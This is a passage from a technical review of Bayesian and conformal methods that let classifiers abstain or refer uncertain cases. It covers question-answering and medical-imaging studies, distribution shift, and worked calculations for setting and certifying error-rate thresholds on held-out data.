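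The studies also used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared IVON with methods that train several networks together, while the question-answering studies mainly compared it with a single AdamW network, with or without dropout. IVON can beat a single AdamW network and still lose to an ensemble, and the VQAv2 results for a three-network AdamW ensemble suggest that this happens at looser risk limits. Cheng and colleagues did not measure abstention, so their results do not contradict the coverage figures.

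Other researchers have also had trouble with IVON. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested it on 170 tabular datasets. For two model sizes, the average of 16 sampled networks had a slightly worse log loss than the network with the mean weights. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds even after a search over 128 combinations of settings. Wieczorek and colleagues warn that IVON's curvature estimate often diverges unless the size of the gradients is limited.

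Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. A developer who switches to IVON will probably need to tune it for abstention and should compare it with a small ensemble.

### Referral in medical images

Medical researchers usually test abstention by removing the most uncertain images from a dataset and measuring errors on the rest. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential test of this kind. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The networks learned from up to 35,126 photographs to recognise cases serious enough to need a specialist. About a fifth of the photographs showed such cases.

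The benchmark ranks photographs by total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. Band and colleagues chose this measure because both noise in an image and uncertainty about the weights can cause a wrong diagnosis. For every referral rate from 0% to 100%, they remove that share of the photographs, starting with the most uncertain, and score the rest. The benchmark includes approximate Bayesian methods and ordinary training.

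It also includes two tests on unfamiliar data. In one, the networks are trained on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 eyes with severe disease. In the other, they are trained on photographs from the United States and tested on 2,929 noisier ones from India, taken with different equipment.

All the eyes in the severe group are diseased, so accuracy there only measures how often a network catches the disease. A network that called every eye diseased would score 100%. Referring a fixed share of the most uncertain photographs requires having the whole set in advance, but a clinic sees patients one at a time and must choose its uncertainty threshold beforehand.

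Recent studies have used various kinds of uncertainty, and not all of them are Bayesian:

| Study | Images | Source of the uncertainty | Bayesian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Retinas (retinopathy) | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Yes, for most methods |
| Wundram and Baumgartner | Retinas (glaucoma) | Variance across ten sampled networks | Yes |
| Shen, Yang and colleagues | Breast-cancer tissue | Monte Carlo dropout | Approximately |
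| *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* | Lung-cancer tissue | Gaussian process and conformal method | In part |
| Yesil's chest X-ray report | Chest X-rays | Entropy of one network's output | No |

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer in scanned tissue slides. It adds a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to an ordinary image classifier. It removes ambiguous regions of each slide, tries to detect slides that do not belong to the task, and abstains on uncertain ones. For the detection step, the researchers collected 631 slides of cancers from other organs. The paper reports substantially fewer errors, but the system combines several components, so the result cannot be credited to the Bayesian part alone. The system's statistical guarantee comes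 from a conformal method, which does not require a correct posterior.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises a study in which a single network decides separately for each of four conditions whether to abstain, based on the entropy of the predicted probability. When the system answered 70% of the cases in one dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the condition) rose by 0.07 to 0.09, and balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. These figures imply a balanced error of roughly a quarter before abstention and nearly a fifth afterwards. Radiologists would read the other 30% of the findings, and many mistakes would remain among those the system answered. The test sets contained 11,212, 8,185 and 5,000 images, according to the project's page, *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms*.

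The X-ray result shows that referral can remove many errors without a posterior over weights. It leaves open whether a posterior would do better, because it does not compare the two approaches on the same images at the same coverage.

All five studies used stored images or samples, and none followed a system in clinical use. They count a referred case as a mistake avoided, but the specialist may get it wrong, and cases that are hard for a network may also be hard for people. A specialist might also read a case differently after learning that the system abstained. Yesil's claim that deferral "protects patients from undetected conditions" would need evidence about what happened to patients after referral.

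### Abstention on unfamiliar questions

A system is most likely to meet confident mistakes when its inputs stop resembling the training data. Wieczorek and colleagues tested this by mixing VQAv2 with AdVQA, a set of harder questions about similar photographs. The table gives coverage at 1% risk for BEiT-3 large:

| Share of AdVQA questions | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
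| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

IVON stayed about four or five points ahead, but its coverage fell by more than four-fifths. When one-third of the questions came from AdVQA, it answered 32.8% of yes-or-no questions but only 1.1% of questions with numeric answers.

These figures assume that someone has used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each mixture. A deployed system would keep the threshold chosen for the old questions, so it would answer more of the new ones than the table suggests. Its error rate would rise above 1% without any warning from the system.

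### Why a better posterior can do worse under shift

On corrupted photographs, Izmailov and colleagues' Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average did no better than a single ordinary network and much worse than an ensemble, so its more accurate posterior did not help on these unfamiliar inputs.

This can happen in a small classifier that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts the sum into a probability with the function Φ used earlier. The input x₂ is a corner pixel that is black (value 0) in every training photograph. As in the two-weight regression, the data don't constrain w₂, so its posterior is still the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary training with weight decay sets w₂ to zero, because that minimises the penalty.

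Now a new camera produces noise in the corner and makes x₂ equal to 3. Suppose that x₁ = 1 and that the data have fixed w₁ at 2. The ordinary network ignores the pixel and gives a confidence of Φ(2), or 98%. Networks drawn from the posterior each multiply the noise by a different random weight, and a quarter of them change their answer. The averaged confidence is

Φ(2/√(1 + 3²)) = 74%

If the pixel has nothing to do with the label, the Bayesian system loses confidence needlessly. With a 90% threshold, it would abstain while the ordinary network answered correctly.

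The averaged answer stays the same in this simple classifier because positive and negative values of w₂ balance out, but they may not in a deeper network. If a unit blocks negative signals, noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 gives it an average output of 1.2 instead of 0. Many such units can shift the signals in later layers enough to change the answer.

The size of the effect depends on the prior and the temperature:

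| Posterior for w₂ | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation 1, T = 1 | 74% |
| Prior standard deviation 0.5, T = 1 | 87% |
| Prior standard deviation 1, T = 0.1 | 93% |
| Ordinary network, w₂ = 0 | 98% |

No amount of data from the old camera would show which row is right. Lowering the temperature helps here by removing uncertainty about a pixel that doesn't matter. This may be why it closed the gap on noisy handwritten digits in Izmailov and colleagues' smaller experiment. If the pixel did matter, lowering the temperature would make the system too confident.

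An ensemble of networks trained with weight decay largely avoids the problem, because w₂ is close to zero in every member. The ensemble is robust because it excludes values of w₂ far from zero, which still have substantial probability under the exact posterior. Excluding them is usually sensible for a dead pixel, which suggests that the fault is in a prior that makes every pixel equally likely to matter.

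### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Corrupted photographs are artificial, and real shifts usually change several things at once. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify stages of sleep from electrical recordings of mice. They then tested the networks on stored recordings from five other groups of animals, including mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats.

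They compared nine approximate Bayesian methods on two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, and ranked predictions by the entropy of the averaged output. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for some of the methods on the five unfamiliar groups.

| Method | U-Sleep | CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.054 | 0.055 |
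| Mean-field variational inference | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| SWAG | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.026 | 0.048 |

SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training, and MultiSWAG combines ten such Gaussians, each from a separately trained network. Temperature scaling made no difference to abstention, as on NLVR2. Mean-field inference helped only slightly, and the ensemble was clearly better on both designs. Averaging over separate solutions seems to have mattered more than modelling the spread of weights around a single solution.

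Some of this gain came from better predictions. On the unfamiliar groups, the ensemble raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the sleep stages, from 76.0 to 82.1 for U-Sleep and from 77.1 to 79.7 for CNN-GRU. The groups were small, with 4 to 28 day-long recordings each. Laboratory, equipment and species often changed together, so the experiment cannot show which kind of shift the ensemble handled well.

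The same entropy score worked less well when Sørensen and colleagues used it to detect disagreement between two independent human scorers. In randomly chosen pairs of one disputed and one undisputed stretch of recording, the disputed stretch had higher entropy 71% to 77% of the time, and the Bayesian methods did not consistently improve on the ordinary network. Using only the posterior spread generally worked worse than using total uncertainty. This would be expected if the scorers disagreed because the signals were ambiguous, since all the sampled networks would then give equally uncertain predictions.

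Damaged signals were even harder to detect. A damaged stretch had higher entropy than a clean one only 44% of the time with one ordinary U-Sleep network, which is worse than guessing, and 51% of the time with the ensemble. An entropy threshold would therefore be almost useless for referring damaged recordings to a person, even though the ensemble halved the area under the risk-coverage curve. A separate check on signal quality would be safer.

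### Prior, loss weight and temperature in these experiments

In the two-weight regression, a small change in the prior or the likelihood weight was enough to change which input the system abstained on. Testing whether this happens in large networks would require varying those settings and measuring abstention each time. None of these studies does both systematically:

| Study | What varied | What it measured |
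|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Shape of the prior, temperature | Accuracy and calibration |
| Wieczorek and colleagues | Optimiser, number of samples, score | Abstention |
| Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues | Method of using the posterior | Abstention |
| Chen | Optimiser, number of samples, posterior width | Abstention; mainly accuracy and calibration for the width |
| Sørensen and colleagues | Approximation, network design | Abstention |

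Sørensen and colleagues chose the prior variance by validation F1 score and used it for every method. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues used different values of λ for different datasets and models, so we cannot separate the effect of λ from the effects of the dataset and model.

After training, Chen rescaled the posterior variances without changing the mean weights. Narrowing the posterior improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse. Widening it a little improved calibration but reduced accuracy slightly, and widening it too far made both worse. (In Chen's paper, a higher temperature means a narrower posterior, the opposite of the convention used here.) In discussing this test, Chen does not report how coverage changed or whether the system abstained on different questions.

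A direct test would train the same network at several values of λ and several prior widths, and record which inputs each version declines at the same coverage. It should rank the inputs once by total uncertainty and once by posterior spread, since the regression and the dead-pixel example suggest that the prior can affect the two differently. Without such a test, the coverage figures show that particular combinations of optimiser, settings and score work well on particular datasets, but not how many of the same questions a system would still answer with another prior or temperature that predicted equally well.

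## Setting and checking an abstention rule with held-out data

A developer can build a reliable abstention rule without deciding whether the posterior represents anyone's belief. The posterior provides a score for each input, and the developer can measure how often the system is right at each score on labelled cases kept out of training. The order of the developer's choices matters because some of them change what a score means.

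### From costs to a threshold

The developer starts by either putting a price on errors and abstentions or setting a limit on the error rate. Suppose a system produces these results on 1,000 labelled cases, and that an error costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.1:

| Confidence needed to answer | Answers | Errors | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 83 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 70 |
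| 0.90 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 60 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 56 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 80 |

At these prices the best threshold is 0.8. A clinic that must keep its error rate below 5% might also pick 0.8, where the observed rate is 4.5%. But 36 errors in 800 answers are weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%, and a clinic that needs stronger evidence will have to accept lower coverage.

The purpose also determines the score: total uncertainty for withholding answers, spread for limiting regret, and the expert's expected improvement for deferral.

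*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compares an ordinary network's highest output probability with the variance of that output under Monte Carlo dropout. The two scores did about equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the highest probability gave an error rate of 10%, while the dropout variance gave more than 20%. This is a good reason to include the highest probability, which is the simpler score, in any comparison.

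Next, the developer fixes the loss, likelihood weight, temperature, prior and inference method. Changing any of these later can move scores across the threshold, and some changes also alter how the inputs rank by score. The developer chooses between candidate settings by comparing their risk-coverage curves on validation data, especially near the risk or coverage at which the system will run.

Accuracy and calibration error can't replace this comparison. Rabanser and Papernot trained three sizes of network on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration in all three but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged, while averaging five networks reduced the gap most. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against vector scaling, because an earlier study found that it consistently made the ranking worse. But vector scaling raised coverage in Wieczorek and colleagues' question-answering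 experiments, so a developer should test it on their own task.

The developer needs to set the threshold on labelled cases that they haven't used for training or for choosing the settings. The candidate that does best out of 20 on a validation set probably does so partly by luck, so its results on that set are too optimistic.

The clinic needs to set a new threshold after any later change, such as retraining, a different number of posterior samples or a new camera. Even without a change, it needs to keep checking the error rate on the cases the system answers. Doctors label only the cases the system defers, so the clinic has to send them a random sample of answered cases as well.

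### Why 299 cases

Suppose the clinic has fixed its threshold and wants to show that fewer than 1% of the system's answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, each answer would be right with probability 0.99, and n independent answers would all be right with probability 0.99ⁿ. A higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

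0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07

The clinic therefore needs 299 answered cases without an error. If the system answers only 20% of inputs, someone must label about 1,500 cases to get that many.

The same reasoning allows for some errors. With k errors among n answers, the upper limit b on the error rate is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k

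where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this bound because it is tighter than the usual approximations. It gives these sample sizes:

| Errors | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% | Answers needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 3 | 773 | 153 |

A good system can fail the test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time. The clinic should plan a larger sample that allows a few errors, and decide the sample size beforehand. Adding cases after a failure until the system passes makes a bad system more likely to pass.

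The calculation also assumes that the test cases are drawn independently from the population the system will serve. Photographs of a patient's two eyes are not independent, so 299 photographs from 150 patients provide less evidence than 299 photographs from 299 patients would.

### Searching over thresholds

Testing 20 thresholds gives a bad system 20 chances to pass. If each threshold had a true error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of passing its test, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. Tests on the same cases have correlated results, which lowers this probability, but it can still be well above 5%.

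A simple correction is to allow each threshold only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. The chance that at least one of the 20 thresholds passes wrongly is then at most the sum of their individual chances, which is 5%. To pass, a threshold now needs 597 answers without an error instead of 299.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn this idea into a general procedure:

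1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, suppose that the true error rate is above the limit. Calculate the p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
4. Use any threshold that remains, normally the one with the highest coverage.

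With 95% confidence, every threshold that remains meets the limit, so the developer can choose freely among them. Here is the procedure applied to the clinic's five thresholds, with a limit of 5%:

| Threshold | Errors / answers | p-value | Passes with Bonferroni | Passes in fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 / 200 | 0.0090 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 | 10 / 400 | 0.0094 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | 20 / 600 | 0.032 | No | Yes |
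| 0.80 | 36 / 800 | 0.29 | No | No |
| 0 | 80 / 1,000 | About 1 | No | Not tested |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of thresholds, here five, so each needs a p-value of at most 0.01. Fixed sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, allows a p-value of up to 0.05 for each, and stops at the first failure. It doesn't need to divide 0.05 because it can't make a mistake without passing the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is too high. That happens at most 5% of the time, and otherwise testing stops there.

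In this example, fixed sequence testing gives 60% coverage and Bonferroni gives 40%, although 80% had looked safe from the raw error rates. The developer must choose the sequence in advance, and starting with too strict a threshold can end the search at once. A threshold with only 50 answers fails even if none are wrong, because its p-value is 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077.

The procedure can also control several error rates at once, such as missed disease among eyes called healthy and false alarms among eyes called diseased. The p-value for a pair of thresholds is then the larger of the p-values for the two error rates.

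Geifman and El-Yaniv search faster by halving the range of thresholds at each step. With about 5,000 calibration images this takes 13 steps, so they divide the permitted failure probability by 13. On CIFAR-10 they aimed for an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence, and on separate test images they reached 0.92% error at 79% coverage. Their proof assumes each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search picks thresholds from the same images using the results of earlier steps. Fixing a list of thresholds beforehand, as in Learn then Test, avoids this problem.

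### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single label. In the split version that Simeone and Romano describe, the developer trains a model on one dataset and computes a score for every case in a second, calibration dataset. The score can be one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With 99 calibration cases and a target of including the correct label 90% of the time, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

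Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of its correct label is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, so the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee does not depend on the prior, the likelihood or the quality of the posterior, although a poor posterior makes the sets less informative.

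The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but does not extend to the subset that the system answers. Suppose the system answers whenever the set contains exactly one label. If half of the sets contain both "healthy" and "diseased", those sets always include the correct label, so the single-label sets need to be right only 80% of the time for an overall rate of 90%. A clinic that expected 90% of the answers to be right would then get twice as many errors as it expected. Simeone and Romano add that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without strong assumptions about the data.

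Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the argument to any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes stricter. One such loss counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. The developer uses the loosest threshold for which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next case being an error. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine errors. But if the system answers only a fifth of inputs, this limit still permits an error rate of 5% among its answers.

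The error rate among answers does not satisfy the theorem's condition, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If a system makes 2 errors in 100 answers and a stricter threshold removes 10 correct answers, the error rate rises from 2% to 2.2%. Conformal risk control can fail badly for losses like this.

Angelopoulos (2026) shows in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that conformal risk control still works for such losses if leaving out one calibration case hardly changes the risk. The correction is to estimate this change and lower the risk limit by that amount. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. Learn then Test was more conservative and answered fewer inputs.

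The correction in that paper needs care at low coverage because it applies to an estimate of loss averaged over all inputs. Bounding the error rate among answers requires dividing the correction by the coverage, which the paper's stated bound does not do. At 20% coverage, a correction of 0.6 points would become 3 points.

In theory, a finer search raises the possible excess over the limit only slightly. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this excess is of the order of √(log(m)/n) for m thresholds and n calibration cases. Going from 100 thresholds to 10,000 multiplies it by 1.4, which doubling the number of calibration cases would offset.

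Conformal guarantees are also averages over calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets led to an error rate of zero and the other half to 2%, the average would meet a 1% target, but a clinic calibrates only once and could get the 2% rate. Learn then Test instead limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target, which is usually what a clinic wants.

None of these guarantees holds under an arbitrary change in the inputs. For conformal prediction, Simeone and Romano bound the loss in the prediction sets' guaranteed coverage at twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration cases and the new cases. A distance of 0.05 would reduce a guarantee of 90% to 80%. A hospital with a new camera would need data from that camera to estimate the distance.

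### Bayesian scores in conformal prediction

*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) uses the posterior predictive density as the conformal score. The method doesn't require setting data aside, because it adds each candidate answer to the training data in turn. This would normally mean refitting the model each time, but the method instead reweights the existing posterior samples in proportion to the probability each assigns to the candidate answer.

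They predicted the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on each of 442 patients, aiming for intervals with 80% coverage. One of their two priors wrongly assumed that there was very little noise:

| Prior on the noise | Coverage, Bayesian | Width, Bayesian | Coverage, conformal | Width, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

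The conformal step widened the intervals by only about 2% with the reasonable prior, but with the bad prior it corrected a serious error that did not show in the posterior.

Average coverage can hide poor coverage in some groups. In a simulation with five groups, the model assumed equal noise in every group. Its ordinary Bayesian intervals had 83% coverage overall, but only 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest. Calibrating within each group changed coverage in those two groups to 81% and 84%, respectively. A clinic can calibrate separately for each age group or camera if each has enough labelled cases.

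The reweighting is harder to apply to a large network. Fong and Holmes say that samples from a variational posterior would need an additional correction, which they had not investigated. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because it works with any fixed posterior and fresh calibration data.

The prior still affects how useful the sets are. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) points out that a good prior gives small sets, while a bad one can make them arbitrarily large without reducing their coverage. With such large sets, a system that answers only when the set is small would almost always abstain.

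They solve this by putting the prior on a trained predictor's errors instead of on its weights. People can have a reasonable opinion about a predictor's average error, but not about the value of a single weight. The prior assumes that the errors average zero, but it has heavy tails, so if the calibration data show a large average error, the prior loses its influence and the method measures distances from that average instead of from zero.

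### The objection that held-out data are wasted

Bayesians can object that cases set aside for calibration cannot inform the posterior. A clinic that treats a rare disease may not have 299 cases to spare. Fong and Holmes themselves find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully, because it concerns the observed data rather than an average over hypothetical repetitions.

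The loss of precision from splitting the data can be modest. In the diabetes example, a non-Bayesian regression that reserved half of its roughly 310 training patients for calibration had intervals 5% wider than one that used them all. A large network trained on little data could lose more.

When labels are scarce, prior information can improve predictions, and we can still calibrate them. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) gives the example of official statistics for small areas. Each area has few observations, so statisticians use a hierarchical model that also uses information from other areas. A conformal step then maintains coverage even if that information is misleading.

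The clinic can also apply Bayes' rule to the error rate itself, which is a single number. With a uniform prior, the probability that the rate is above 1% after n error-free answers is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, so 298 error-free answers, one fewer than before, give 95% certainty that the rate is no higher than 1%. If evidence from other hospitals counts as much as 199 error-free answers, the clinic needs only 99 of its own. Someone must argue that the hospitals are similar enough, but doctors can discuss that assumption and check it against records.

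The objection is right that held-out calibration offers no guarantee when conditions are new and no labels exist. But the posterior offers none either, because its confidence about a new kind of input can come almost entirely from the prior, as in the dead-pixel example. Deliu and Liseo call it "a form of misrepresentation" to give intervals a probabilistic interpretation when they lack valid long-run coverage. This is too harsh on an expert who states the assumptions, but it is fair criticism of a screen that shows a doctor "95%" without mentioning a prior. Until labels arrive, it is safer to send all cases from the new camera to a doctor.

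### Putting the costs into the fit

The procedure described so far fits the posterior first and considers the costs afterwards. Loss-calibrated inference, which Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2011, includes the costs in the fit. Let u(a, w) be the expected benefit of action a if w are the true weights, on a scale where every benefit is positive. Abstaining can be one of the actions. For each action, the method finds the distribution q that minimises

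F(q) − E_q[log u(a, w)]

where F is the penalised loss behind Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the lowest minimum. If q can be any distribution, the minimiser is the posterior multiplied by u(a, w) and rescaled to add up to one.

In the bag of coins example, the posterior probability of a two-headed coin after two heads is 80%. Suppose an action has a benefit of 2 if the coin has two heads and 1 if it is fair. The fitted probability of "two-headed" is then

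(0.8 × 2) / (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 89%

The method still picks the best action, because the minimum is lowest for the action with the highest average benefit. But only 80% of these coins have two heads. The 89% depends on the stakes as well as the evidence, so it isn't a degree of belief about the coin.

With an exact posterior, this method gives the same decision as applying the costs afterwards. It can help when q must come from a simple family, such as the mean-field family, that cannot match the posterior everywhere, because the extra term favours a close match where it most affects the decision.

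Loss-calibrated inference must be refitted when the loss assigned to a missed diagnosis changes, whereas the usual procedure needs only a new threshold. Its fitted probabilities also need the same tests on held-out data. A developer can therefore compare its average decision loss on validation data with that of an ordinary posterior and a separate threshold.

### A proposed test of sensitivity to the settings

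The experiments on abstention did not establish how many decisions depend on the prior, likelihood weight and temperature. A developer could measure this with the following proposed test, which is not an established procedure.

The developer first lists several defensible priors, likelihood weights and temperatures. A prior might be defensible if networks drawn from it behave plausibly, and a likelihood weight above 1 might be defensible if records show that several labellers agreed on each label. The developer then refits the network with each setting and drops any version that predicts clearly worse on validation data. Finally, the developer uses each remaining version to score the same large set of inputs. These inputs don't need labels, but they should include some unusual cases.

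Two counts are useful for each pair of versions. One keeps the original threshold and counts how many accept-or-abstain decisions change. The other gives each version its own threshold, so that all have the same coverage, and counts again. In the two-weight regression, where the system originally abstained on input A and answered B, the counts would be:

| Change | Decisions changed at the same threshold | Decisions changed at the same coverage |
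|---|---|---|
| T from 1 to 0.1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| τ from 1 to 10 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| α from 1 to 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A new threshold can undo the change for T, but not the changes for τ and α.

These counts need a baseline, because two networks that differ only in their random seed will also disagree on some inputs. If two versions each answer 80% of inputs and their rankings are unrelated, they will disagree on 32% of decisions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A 6% disagreement between priors would matter little if changing the seed produced 5%, but much more if it produced 1%.

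Refitting the network for every combination of four priors, three likelihood weights and three seeds would take 36 training runs, so a developer with a large network might change one setting at a time. For a Gaussian posterior, rescaling the variances after training approximates a change in temperature and takes little compute.

The report should count and list the inputs whose decisions change. If most of them come from one camera or one group of patients, labelling more cases of that kind is probably the best use of the budget. Meanwhile, the system could answer only when all versions would answer. That would be a new rule, so it would need its own test on fresh labelled cases.

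A low count would not show that the decisions are right, because all the versions may share the same fault. For example, varying the temperature would not have exposed the mean-field approximation's ranking error, which was the same at every temperature. The list of settings should therefore include at least one other inference method, such as a small ensemble.
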